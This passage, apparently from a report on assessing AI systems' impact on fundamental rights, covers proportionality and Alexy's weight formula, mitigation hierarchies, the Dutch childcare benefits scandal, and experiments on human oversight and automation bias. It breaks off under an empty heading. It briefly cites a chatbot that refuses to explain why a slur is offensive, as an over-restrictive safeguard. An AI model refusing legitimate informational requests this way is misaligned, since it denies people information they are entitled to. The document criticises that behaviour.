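The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition cameras on street furniture in Croydon, London, for six months. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. To judge necessity, an assessor would also need to know how many of those arrests the police would have made without the cameras, which these figures do not show.

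The police plan to put similar cameras in the West End by the end of 2026. Akiko Hart, director of the campaign group Liberty, has called on them to pause until the dedicated law promised by the government is in place (Foot, 2026, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*). In September, with legislation still pending, the police were going ahead (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Met Police Pushes Ahead With Facial Recognition Rollout Despite Calls for Regulation*). The lack of a dedicated statute does not by itself make the cameras unlawful, since the judges in Bridges accepted that published policies could be enough. But without one, much depends on how tightly the force's own policies limit its officers.

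### Alexy's weight formula

The last stage leaves the most room for disagreement, and the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposed a formula to make the reasoning behind it explicit. In its basic form, it compares a right with the aim that competes with it:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top line concerns the right. I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with it, A₁ is its importance in the abstract, and R₁ is how reliable the evidence of the interference is. The bottom line concerns the aim, and I₂ is how much not taking the measure would set it back. Alexy gives a light effect the value 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 4. Reliability is 1 if the evidence is certain, ½ if it is plausible and ¼ if it is merely not evidently false. If W is greater than 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If W is less than 1, the measure is justified. If W is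 exactly 1, the two sides are equal and the legislature may choose.

Suppose the benefits authority insists on suspending payments. An assessor considers weeks without income a serious interference (4), but the error rate comes from a small test, so the evidence is only plausible (½). The loss to public funds without suspensions would be moderate (2) and is certain (1). The right and the aim have the same abstract importance (1). The first row of the table shows the result, and each other row changes one assumption.

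| Assumption | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | (4 × 1 × ½) ÷ (2 × 1 × 1) = 1 | Tie |
| A larger test confirms the error rate | (4 × 1 × 1) ÷ (2 × 1 × 1) = 2 | The right prevails |
| The assessor calls the interference moderate | (2 × 1 × ½) ÷ (2 × 1 × 1) = ½ | The authority prevails |
| A serious effect is worth 3 instead of 4 | (3 × 1 × ½) ÷ (2 × 1 × 1) = ¾ | The authority prevails |

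Critics say the formula is falsely precise, and the table supports them. The result depends on whether someone calls the interference "serious" or "moderate", which is the point in dispute, and on a numerical scale that Alexy chose. Alexy doubled the values so that a right would become disproportionately harder to override as the interference grows more serious, but this does not show that a serious interference is exactly twice as bad as a moderate one.

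The reliability factor can also benefit an organisation that tests its AI poorly. In the first row, the authority's poor testing leaves only weak evidence of harm, which reduces the weight of the right. The Hague judges, by contrast, held the lack of verifiable information against the State. An assessor who uses the formula should do the same, and not discount a harm because the organisation failed to investigate it.

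Alexy defends the formula on the grounds that it shows the structure of a legal argument and does not replace it, since people still have to give reasons for every value. Used that way, it can help two assessors see that they agree about the harm to recipients but disagree about the harm to public funds, though the final number adds little to that.

### Combining risk scenarios with a balancing test

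Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) try to combine risk assessment with the proportionality test in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*. An assessor describes the scenarios in which an organisation might use a system, and estimates the risk in each from four factors borrowed from climate change research: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. For software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, poor training data would be a hazard. Exposure means what the hazard could damage, such as equality or the right to a defence. A defendant's poverty or ethnicity could add to their vulnerability, and response covers measures that reduce the risk. The assessor then weighs the system's benefits against the likely harm.

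AI should be assessed scenario by scenario because the same system can pass the test in one setting and fail it in another. For instance, using facial recognition to find a missing child and using it to identify protesters need separate assessments, even though the technology is the same. One criticism of the AI Act is that it classifies systems mainly by intended use, which may decide the balance in advance and make the rules too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

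Under this method, every conclusion is also provisional. A right applies unless there is a justified exception, and new evidence can remove the justification. If a police force introduces facial recognition believing it is accurate for everyone, and tests later reveal bias, the force has to adjust the system or stop using it. This usefully adds to the proportionality test, because a judgment like Bridges concerns particular past events, while a deployed system may change every year.

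Ferrigno and colleagues also suggest a score, which is less convincing. The assessor ranks the rights at stake in a scenario, and each right is worth the number of ranked rights divided by its position. The score is the total for the rights that the assessor chooses to uphold minus the total for those that the system sets back. In one of their examples, a developer trains an AI system on patients' data without consent during a lethal pandemic. Privacy ranks first of two, so it is worth 2 ÷ 1 = 2, and public health is worth 2 ÷ 2 = 1. Upholding public health and setting back privacy gives a score of 1 − 2 = −1. But the score doesn't measure how far the system sets each right back, so using patients' ages and publishing their full medical records would both come out at −1.

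The paper presents its framework as conceptual and leaves a complete formal model to future work. It also starts from the premise that rights are not absolute, so an assessor using the method has to check separately whether a scenario threatens an absolute right, which may not be balanced against other interests.

### A justified interference and an acceptable risk

Safety engineers usually add safeguards until the residual risk is acceptable, and the AI Act takes the same approach to high-risk systems. Under the proportionality test, however, even a small interference with a right needs a justification.

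Suppose the benefits authority improves its model until it wrongly suspends only 98 honest people instead of 3,920. An engineer might well accept an error rate of 0.1%. But if the authority could keep paying people while it investigates, those 98 suspensions are still unnecessary, and each person affected has the same objection as before. Conversely, in a lethal pandemic, a health authority might be able to justify using patients' data without consent even if a serious intrusion on privacy remained after every safeguard.

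The Council of Europe's HUDERIA triage weighs benefits against risks and lets the team count social benefits beyond the system's main purpose. The proportionality test is narrower, because a measure must be justified by the aim it pursues. Under HUDERIA, for example, the benefits authority could count the jobs its fraud programme creates, although those jobs don't justify stopping an honest person's payments. A team can avoid this problem by counting only benefits that serve the stated aim whenever a right is at stake.

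### Whether risk regulation weakens rights

Some scholars fear that risk regulation treats rights as one more factor to weigh against benefits. They worry partly that it could shift the burden of justification. Under human rights law, a government must justify interfering with a right. If a regulator asks only whether the risk is acceptable, the people affected may have to prove that it is too high. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a similar objection to balancing by courts, arguing that rights lose their special priority over policy goals once judges weigh the two against each other.

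This concern is more serious when the organisation does the weighing itself. Unlike a judge, an authority that has paid for a fraud model has a stake in whether it goes ahead. It can describe the benefits generously, choose a favourable definition of the harm and conclude that the balance is fair. Article 27 of the AI Act does not require anyone to approve that conclusion before the authority starts using the system.

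Defenders of balancing reply that most rights have always been subject to limits, so risk regulators did not invent the practice. The balancing analysis in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* is more vulnerable to the critics' objection where it includes the cost of regulation to companies and public authorities. Companies have a right to conduct business under the EU Charter, but an authority's wish to save administrative costs is not a right and should carry much less weight against someone's income or privacy.

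Risk regulation can also prevent harm before anyone has to sue. South Wales Police had been scanning faces for more than three years before the appeal judges ruled on it, and most of the people scanned had no practical reason to go to court. A 2017 assessment of who could go on a watchlist and where the police could use the cameras might have exposed the same faults before the first deployment.

The result can therefore depend on whether assessors complete the earlier stages before weighing benefits. If the benefits authority skipped to the balancing stage, it would compare a net gain of €2.184 million with the hardship of 3,920 honest people, and might decide that the money mattered more. At the necessity stage, it would have found that it could keep most of that gain without stopping anyone's payments before a check.

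## Choosing mitigations and providing remedies

Once a team knows which impacts are severe and which it cannot justify, it has to choose measures to address them, putting those that prevent harm ahead of those that remedy it afterwards. No set of safeguards can prevent all harm, so the organisation also has to arrange remedies for the people it still harms.

### The mitigation hierarchy

In HUDERIA, the Council of Europe ranks measures on four levels, from most to least preferred. The table applies these levels to the benefits authority's fraud model from the earlier example.

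| Level | What the organisation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoid | Changes the system, or how it will use it, so that the harm does not occur | The authority keeps paying everyone until an investigator has checked their case |
| 2. Mitigate | Makes the harm smaller or less likely | It retrains the model to flag fewer honest people, especially in the ethnic minority |
| 3. Restore | Returns people to their earlier position or an equivalent one | After a wrongful suspension, it pays the arrears, covers late fees and deletes the suspicion of fraud from every file |
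| 4. Compensate | Pays, in money or in kind, for what it cannot restore | It pays a family that lost its home because it could not pay the rent |

Only the first two levels apply before launch. After launch, the authority may need several at once, for example to restore one family's payments while correcting the fault for everyone else. A gradual launch can also be a mitigation, because a trial in one town limits how many people a fault can affect.

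HUDERIA reserves compensation for cases where the other approaches are neither possible nor effective. People receive compensation only after they have been harmed, and usually only if they discover the mistake, prove it and make a claim. In the benefits example, only one in 40 of the honest people who were flagged received any. An organisation that was free to choose compensation would also have less reason to fix the system, since it could treat violations as a running cost.

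HUDERIA does not define when a team may move down a level, so a team could dismiss avoidance as unfeasible merely because it costs money. The necessity stage of the proportionality test helps guard against this, because the team must record each less intrusive alternative and its reason for rejecting it.

A safeguard can also create new risks. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that refuses to explain why a racial slur is offensive because the question contains the slur. The filter protects people from discrimination but restricts access to information. BSR recommends "counterbalancing", which adapts the reasoning of human rights courts. The team asks much the same questions as in the proportionality test, checks that the restriction does not discriminate, and looks for another way to uphold the core of the restricted right. If several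 solutions pass, the team can consult the people affected about which to choose. BSR rejects "risk tolerance", the common commercial practice of accepting some risk and doing little or nothing about it.

### Cause, contribution and linkage

Several organisations may be involved in the same harm. Under the UN Guiding Principles, what each must do depends on whether it causes the harm, contributes to it or is only linked to it. BSR gives examples from AI. A security company that builds a surveillance tool and uses it on dissidents causes the harm. A supplier that knowingly sells a developer training data full of discriminatory content contributes to it. The supplier must end its own part in the harm, help to provide a remedy and use its influence to reduce the harm that remains. If criminals get around a chatbot's robust safeguards to spread disinformation, the developer is only linked to the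 harm, so it must use its influence but does not have to provide the remedy itself.

The Guiding Principles call this influence "leverage", meaning the ability to change the behaviour of whoever is causing the harm. A company can exert it through contract terms, training, product design or direct pressure, or by acting with other companies. A company with too little leverage should try to gain more. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after assessing whether leaving would itself harm people.

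Suppose a developer licenses a language model to a software vendor. The vendor uses it to build a tool that reads benefit claims and flags suspicious ones, and a public agency automatically stops payments to everyone the tool flags. The tool often misreads foreign documents, so immigrants lose money they are entitled to.

The agency causes the harm because it stops payments without checking the claims. It must end the practice and repay people. It would have to do so even without the Guiding Principles, since a public body has direct duties under human rights law.

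The vendor contributes to the harm if it designed the tool to stop payments automatically or advertised that nobody needed to check the results. In that case, it should change the design for all its customers and help pay for the remedy. If the contract required a manual check and the agency secretly skipped it, the vendor is probably only linked to the harm. Once it finds out, it should press the agency to restore the check, and could threaten to withdraw the licence.

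If the developer tested the model on foreign documents, told the vendor about the errors and prohibited automatic decisions on benefits, it is probably only linked to the harm. If it knew about the errors and didn't tell the vendor, it contributed. It cannot avoid responsibility by not testing, because a company that should have known about a harm and did nothing may also be contributing to it.

BSR acknowledges that the line between contributing to a harm and being linked to it is blurred and can shift over time. Companies usually decide for themselves which applies to them, and they have a financial reason to choose "linked". The three organisations in the example would do better to agree in their contracts who investigates complaints, who pays for mistakes and who can switch the tool off.

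### What an effective remedy needs

A recipient whose payments stop may not know that software was involved, so the agency has to tell them. It also has to give reasons specific enough to dispute. A recipient can't do much with "your claim received a high risk score", but if they are told "our records show that you worked for this employer from March to May", they can ask the employer for a letter proving otherwise. They need somewhere to complain and an answer before their rent is due. The person who decides the complaint must be able to examine the evidence and reverse the decision. If the decision was wrong, the agency has to repair the damage and correct any errors it passed on to other public bodies.

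On remedies, the Council of Europe's HUDERIA mainly advises organisations to document their systems and give people information clear enough to use in legal proceedings. It leaves the remedies themselves to national and international law. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle many people to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main reasons for the decision. Article 85 lets people complain to the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems but does not decide individual benefit claims. The recipient would still have to appeal in the ordinary way or go to court to get the money back.

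An internal appeal is not an effective remedy if it cannot change the decision. Suppose a clerk responds to a complaint by rerunning the same data through the model, gets the same result and confirms the suspension. The agency can report that it has an appeals procedure, although nobody has considered the recipient's evidence. The results of appeals can expose this. In the earlier example, 77% of the people flagged were honest, so if reviewers upheld nearly every suspension, something would be wrong with the reviews. Even reviewers with full powers may defer to the model, which is a problem of human oversight.

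### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and can later reclaim it. For years the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded sums that many could not repay. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model that scored applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

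The model influenced whom officials checked, but not how much a parent then had to repay. The tax authority read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs could lose the whole year's allowance. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019.

Officials made matters worse. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, lists five signs that they were biased against a parent:

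- They stopped the allowance without assessing the individual case.
- They demanded too many documents.
- They carried out a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- They did not ask for information they knew was missing.
- They refused or cut the allowance over the slightest irregularity.

None of these signs concerns the risk model, so the number of recognised victims does not show how many the model selected. The selection would have been fairer if the model had ignored nationality, but the selected parents would still have faced the same ruinous demands. A wrong flag would have cost many parents far less if they had been able to keep the part of the allowance they could account for. A rights assessment therefore has to examine the rules and decisions that follow a flag as well as the model.

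### Harm that money cannot reverse

The government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims by the end of 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), official answers to questions from the lower house of parliament. This number may be too high. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which cited seven sources and internal documents. The ministry calls NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. It argues that its postal records show only that officials sent parents a standard letter, not whether or how the parents replied. It will not reassess the cases, partly because this would create uncertainty for families.

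The tax authority can return money it wrongly reclaimed, but some of the damage is permanent or very hard to repair. In Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026), a family's lawyer describes the first civil case to establish a link between the scandal and psychiatric symptoms. The parents had fallen deep into debt after the authority demanded tens of thousands of euros, and an independent examination found that the scandal had harmed them and their children.

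Some victims' children also spent time in care, and no payment can give them back that time with their parents. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes two sisters, aged 12 and 13, who had recently returned to their parents from a foster family. The government had promised to reassess all such placements, which might have shown how many resulted from the scandal, but it is not doing so for now.

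On 25 November 2026 the Hague District Court held the State liable to the children of one victim, as Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports. The tax authority had reclaimed large sums from their mother over eight years, partly by withholding other benefits, until the family was in serious financial distress. Although the childcare allowance rules protected only the mother, as the applicant, the judges held that the State could have foreseen the effect on the family and should have considered the children's interests, as the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires. They called the case exceptional and said the State would not automatically be liable to every victim's children. Even so, assessors who consider only the people who apply for a benefit may overlook harm to family members for which the State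 could be liable.

### How far compensation has got

By the end of 2025, the government had spent about €6.9 billion of the €11.3 billion budgeted for the recovery operation. Basic compensation accounted for just over €1.7 billion of the spending. The operation also deals with families' debts and provides practical support. Victims received an average of about €40,400 after a full assessment, and about 60% of them received the minimum of €30,000.

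Officials had assessed nearly all of the more than 69,000 applications by then. They recognised 14,805 parents as victims only after the full assessment, not after the quick first test. These parents are about a third of all recognised victims, so it mattered a great deal that a second review could change the outcome. Formal objections have so far led to far fewer recognitions. Nearly 14,000 parents objected after the full assessment, but only 92 more were recognised as a result, though 8,703 objections were still open. The low number could mean that the full assessments were accurate or that objections rarely work. The committee that advises on objections is meant to be independent, but the state secretary in charge of the operation appoints its members.

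Delay has weakened the remedy further. Courts ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide by a set date, and it missed the deadline in 14,083 cases, or 79%. In June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that financial penalties were no longer an effective incentive. Parents also struggled to find out what officials had written about them. They asked for their files in November 2019, and a state secretary promised to provide them within a month. Parliament was still debating the problem in March 2026 (Tweede Kamer, *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt*, 2026). The average wait for a file fell from 91 days in 2025 to 45 in early 2026.

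Parents can claim for further losses, such as lost income. More than 20,000 had done so by June 2026, and the finance ministry expected about 26,000 claims in total. The original procedure would have taken at least another 10 to 20 years, so the government moved parents to two faster ones. In one, a foundation listens to parents' stories before assessing the damage, which takes about three months. The other is an online service that can make an offer within a month. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that four in five victims choose the foundation. They may want someone to hear them out, or they may expect a larger payment.

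The government aims to compensate everyone by the end of 2027, but it will miss that target unless the foundation Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel speeds up. According to its *Leermonitor* (2026), the foundation had completed 2,880 cases by 31 July, with 6,181 in progress. It completes about 300 a month and needs to reach at least 675. At the current rate, the cases already in progress would take until spring 2028.

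### Monitoring and suspending a system

An organisation should continue to check for harm until it retires the system. HUDERIA lists changes that can make an assessment out of date. They include new data, a redesign, a security flaw, a harmful incident, a change in the law, and changes in how people behave or how officials record information. HUDERIA leaves the exact triggers to the organisation, which should set them before launch, while it has no bad results to explain away. The benefits authority could decide to reassess its model if:

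- the vendor or the developer of the underlying model changes it
- the error rate for honest people in the minority rises above an agreed limit
- reviewers overturn more suspensions than expected
- the authority wants to use the scores for another benefit
- parliament changes the penalties for a mistake on a claim.

The last trigger matters because the same wrong flag does more damage when the penalty is harsher, even if the model has not changed.

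BSR recommends tracking mitigations with numbers and feedback from the people affected. Complaints alone are a poor measure, because people may not know that a model flagged them or may be too afraid to complain. The authority should also have independent investigators check a random sample of cases, including some that the model did not flag. Otherwise it might count every parent who failed to produce a receipt as a fraudster, which would make the model look accurate. Retraining the model on these false cases would teach it to repeat the mistake.

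HUDERIA does not specify who may suspend a system. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to believe that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, which can order corrections or take the system off the market. A provider that hosts the software may be able to cut off access itself. Inside the benefits authority, a named official should have the power to stop the model immediately, without permission from the manager whose budget depends on the fraud it finds.

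The authority also needs a plan for running the service without the model. If payments continue while investigators make random checks, switching off the model means the authority loses some money to undetected fraud. If staff have to hold every claim until the model is working again, the suspension could leave far more people without an income than the model's errors did.

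## How much human oversight reduces the risk

Human oversight means that people monitor a system or review its outputs and can overrule or stop it. The official who can stop the fraud model is one example. In interviews, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found that organisations rely heavily on oversight. It is an attractive mitigation because hiring a reviewer is usually easier than rebuilding a model. But a reviewer reduces the risk only by catching mistakes, and in experiments people have often missed them or overruled a system that was right.

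### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore a last layer of protection and does not excuse a badly made system. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

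The people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse a particular output
- stop it safely.

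A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each of them would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, 9% would get past both. In practice the same resemblance may well fool both people, so the gain would be smaller. EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate, although a false match in those fields could deprive someone of their liberty.

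Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias. Software design contributes to it, but so do reviewers' motivation and the organisation they work for, which the provider does not control. Yet only the provider has a duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias. The benefits authority's vendor could comply by putting a warning on every screen, even if the authority gave its reviewers two minutes per case.

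Laux and Ruschemeier also expect enforcement to be difficult. To prove that a reviewer relied too much on a system, a regulator has to know what the right decision would have been, which is unknown for many decisions. They question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it, and suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to the latest research.

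### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

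The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a human whether or not that person does anything useful. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 try to prevent this by requiring that oversight be meaningful rather than token, and that the person responsible have the authority and competence to change the decision. If the benefits authority's system stops payments and a clerk approves every flag without opening the file, the decision is still solely automated.

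The EU Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It explained the method in general terms but refused to disclose the factors it used and their weights, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision.

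The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that had referred the case said that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges also said that applying Article 22 only to the lender would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would have no duty under the article to explain the score and the lender would not have the information to do so. They left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

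After the SCHUFA ruling, an assessor has to look at what determines the outcome in practice, not at who formally makes the decision. The hospital's nursing filter is a good example, because its score in effect rejects everyone outside the top fifth. The hospital could try to distinguish its case because the ruling concerned two separate companies, but the reasoning about scores that effectively determine the outcome would still be hard to answer.

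Article 22 of the GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed amendments that would have weakened it, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, but member states dropped that proposal in an early compromise text. They agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

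### Forms of oversight

People can oversee an AI system by approving each decision, by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong, or by reviewing its results in aggregate, and each kind of oversight catches different mistakes.

| Form | What the benefits authority might do | What this can catch | What this tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | A reviewer examines every flag before payments stop | A mistake about one person, such as an out-of-date income record | Patterns across cases, because each case may look plausible on its own |
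| Watching and intervening | A supervisor watches the number of flags and can pause the model | A sudden fault, such as a failed data feed that flags thousands of people overnight | Errors that continue at a steady rate |
| Reviewing results in aggregate | An analyst compares error rates between groups every month | Discrimination and gradual decline | Harm to people who lost their payments before the analysis |

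A reviewer who approves individual decisions could work carefully for a year without noticing that the model makes more mistakes about honest people in an ethnic minority. Only an analyst who compares error rates across groups would see the pattern, but the analyst's report would come too late for a family that has already missed its rent. An authority that faces a serious risk of both discrimination and immediate harm to individuals therefore needs more than one form of oversight.

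In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) recommend at least three layers of oversight for similar reasons. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct the AI's report on one patient, a developer might retrain the system after noticing its performance had drifted, and a compliance officer might use patients' complaints to insist on retraining. They define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, a demanding standard that a reviewer who works hard but changes nothing does not meet.

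### A mitigation and a guarantee

Human oversight has two roles that rights assessments often fail to separate. It can be a mitigation, which is supposed to reduce the number or severity of wrong decisions, and an assessor can ask for evidence that it does. It can also be a guarantee that a person considers the case, can explain the decision and is accountable for it. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness under the AI Act, makes a similar distinction by linking oversight both to preventing discrimination and to accountability and empathy.

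A guarantee of human review can have value even if it does not improve accuracy. Suppose reviewers at a benefits authority made as many mistakes as the model. A mother whose payments stopped could still talk to an official who had read her file, explain that her son was in hospital, and hold the official to what they told her. A court could ask that official for reasons. Courts and parliaments find it much harder to hold an authority to account if every official can say that the decision came from the computer.

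An experiment suggests that people do value this. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 job seekers in the United States to make eight choices each between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered explanations, appeals, a human alternative from the start and an independent bias audit.

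Giving a human the final decision made people about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% made them about 29 points more likely. The right to an appeal added about 16 points, and a bias audit added 7.

The value participants placed on an appeal hardly changed between error rates of 10% and 30%. If they had wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher rate, so the result is consistent with people wanting an appeal partly for its own sake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge other explanations, including that participants may have doubted appeals would work in a system that made so many mistakes. The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeals cost nothing and involved no delay.

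Applicants' preferences do not determine their legal rights, and applicants may overestimate how much human involvement protects them. Participants rated a system in which a human considers AI suggestions only 3 points higher than one in which the AI screens applicants first, even though in the second system no human sees the applicants the AI rejects. The nursing filter also screens applicants first, so the recruiter's final say may reassure them more than it should.

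The guarantee can also be unfair to the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for harm without giving them the means to prevent it. An official who signs 200 suspensions a day under orders to keep up with the model is there mainly to take the blame. An assessor should therefore record oversight's role as a guarantee separately from its role in reducing risk. The guarantee belongs under accountability and remedies, and it does not justify a lower estimate of the likelihood of harm.

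### Automation bias and its opposite

Researchers knew about automation bias in aviation and other fields long before today's AI. It can make a reviewer miss a mistake they would have noticed without the machine, or follow bad advice that contradicts their own evidence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore advice that is better than one's own judgement. A reviewer can also accept advice that fits their prejudices and reject advice that does not. All three weaken oversight, but they need different remedies. Training people to distrust a system, for example, may reduce automation bias but make aversion worse.

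Ben Green's 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reviewed 41 such policies. He concluded that people were generally unable to do what the policies expected of them, and that the policies therefore lent legitimacy to flawed systems. He proposed that an agency should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and that evidence supports the planned oversight, before using the algorithm. Green's review came before the AI Act and most of the experiments below. The experiments complicate his account of why oversight fails, but they support his view that agencies should have to prove it works.

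### Recruiters and bankers with fair and discriminatory AI

The largest of these experiments comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI.

They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. For the hiring scenario, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending scenario, they borrowed experimental money that tripled in value and decided how much to give back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured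 men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third had advice from a generic model. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen had done well. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

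The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and turned into a bias against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The warning evidently did not protect the applicants, which is discouraging for the AI Act because it relies on making reviewers aware of a problem.

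Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the generic AI still reversed the direction of the gender bias, so a system can spread its bias even when users often reject its recommendations, by slightly influencing thousands of decisions in the same direction.

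The researchers also conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Those preferences affected their choices, but no more strongly than among people who had no AI. The fair AI did not free participants from their prejudices, but it also did not help them act on those prejudices more precisely, which was one of the researchers' worries.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first point well, but it provides less evidence of how much worse the AI would have been on its own, because the main comparison was with people who had no AI. Oversight may still have reduced discrimination. The generic AI strongly favoured men and participants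 often ignored it, so their choices were probably less biased against women than the AI's own would have been.

In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals explained how they make decisions at work. They saw themselves as representing their employers and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, and complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring both overrides and final outcomes for bias. The EU Policy Lab adds that decision-makers should see data on their own performance and possible biases.

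People followed biased advice much more closely in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen CVs with simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time. The difference between 55% and 90% may come from the participants, the pay or the way the advice appeared on screen. An assessor cannot assume that a figure from one experiment applies to another organisation's reviewers.

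### An experiment in which support helped

People can do better if the system shows them what to look out for. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal expertise to decide whether to grant prisoners parole. Each person made decisions without help, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a picture showing how ethnically biased the AI might be. The order varied so that practice would not favour one condition.

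The prisoners' profiles came from American criminal records, in which ethnicity, sex and reoffending are correlated. To separate them, the researchers assigned each criminal history and its outcome to four fictional people: a white man, a white woman, a Black man and a Black woman. Any difference in how participants treated these groups therefore could not come from differences in their records.

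With the pictures, participants showed significantly less bias by both ethnicity and sex than when they decided alone. They were also slightly fairer than with unexplained recommendations, and did the task better. Sex bias fell even though the pictures concerned only ethnicity, perhaps because a reminder about one kind of bias makes people more careful about others.

The study was small and used a simulated AI. The researchers balanced its recommendations and generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment did not test whether people can correct a model that consistently discriminates. The main improvement was over the decisions people made unaided. Even so, the study suggests that specific information can help when people receive it as they decide, whereas the general warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not help.

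Other kinds of explanation have a poorer record. Daish and colleagues describe one earlier study in which explaining an AI's advice made people more willing to accept it but no more accurate, and another in which explanations sometimes made joint decisions less accurate. Because an explanation can make bad advice more persuasive, the benefits authority should test whether showing reviewers the reasons for a flag helps them find wrong flags.

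### Adding reviewers to the benefits example

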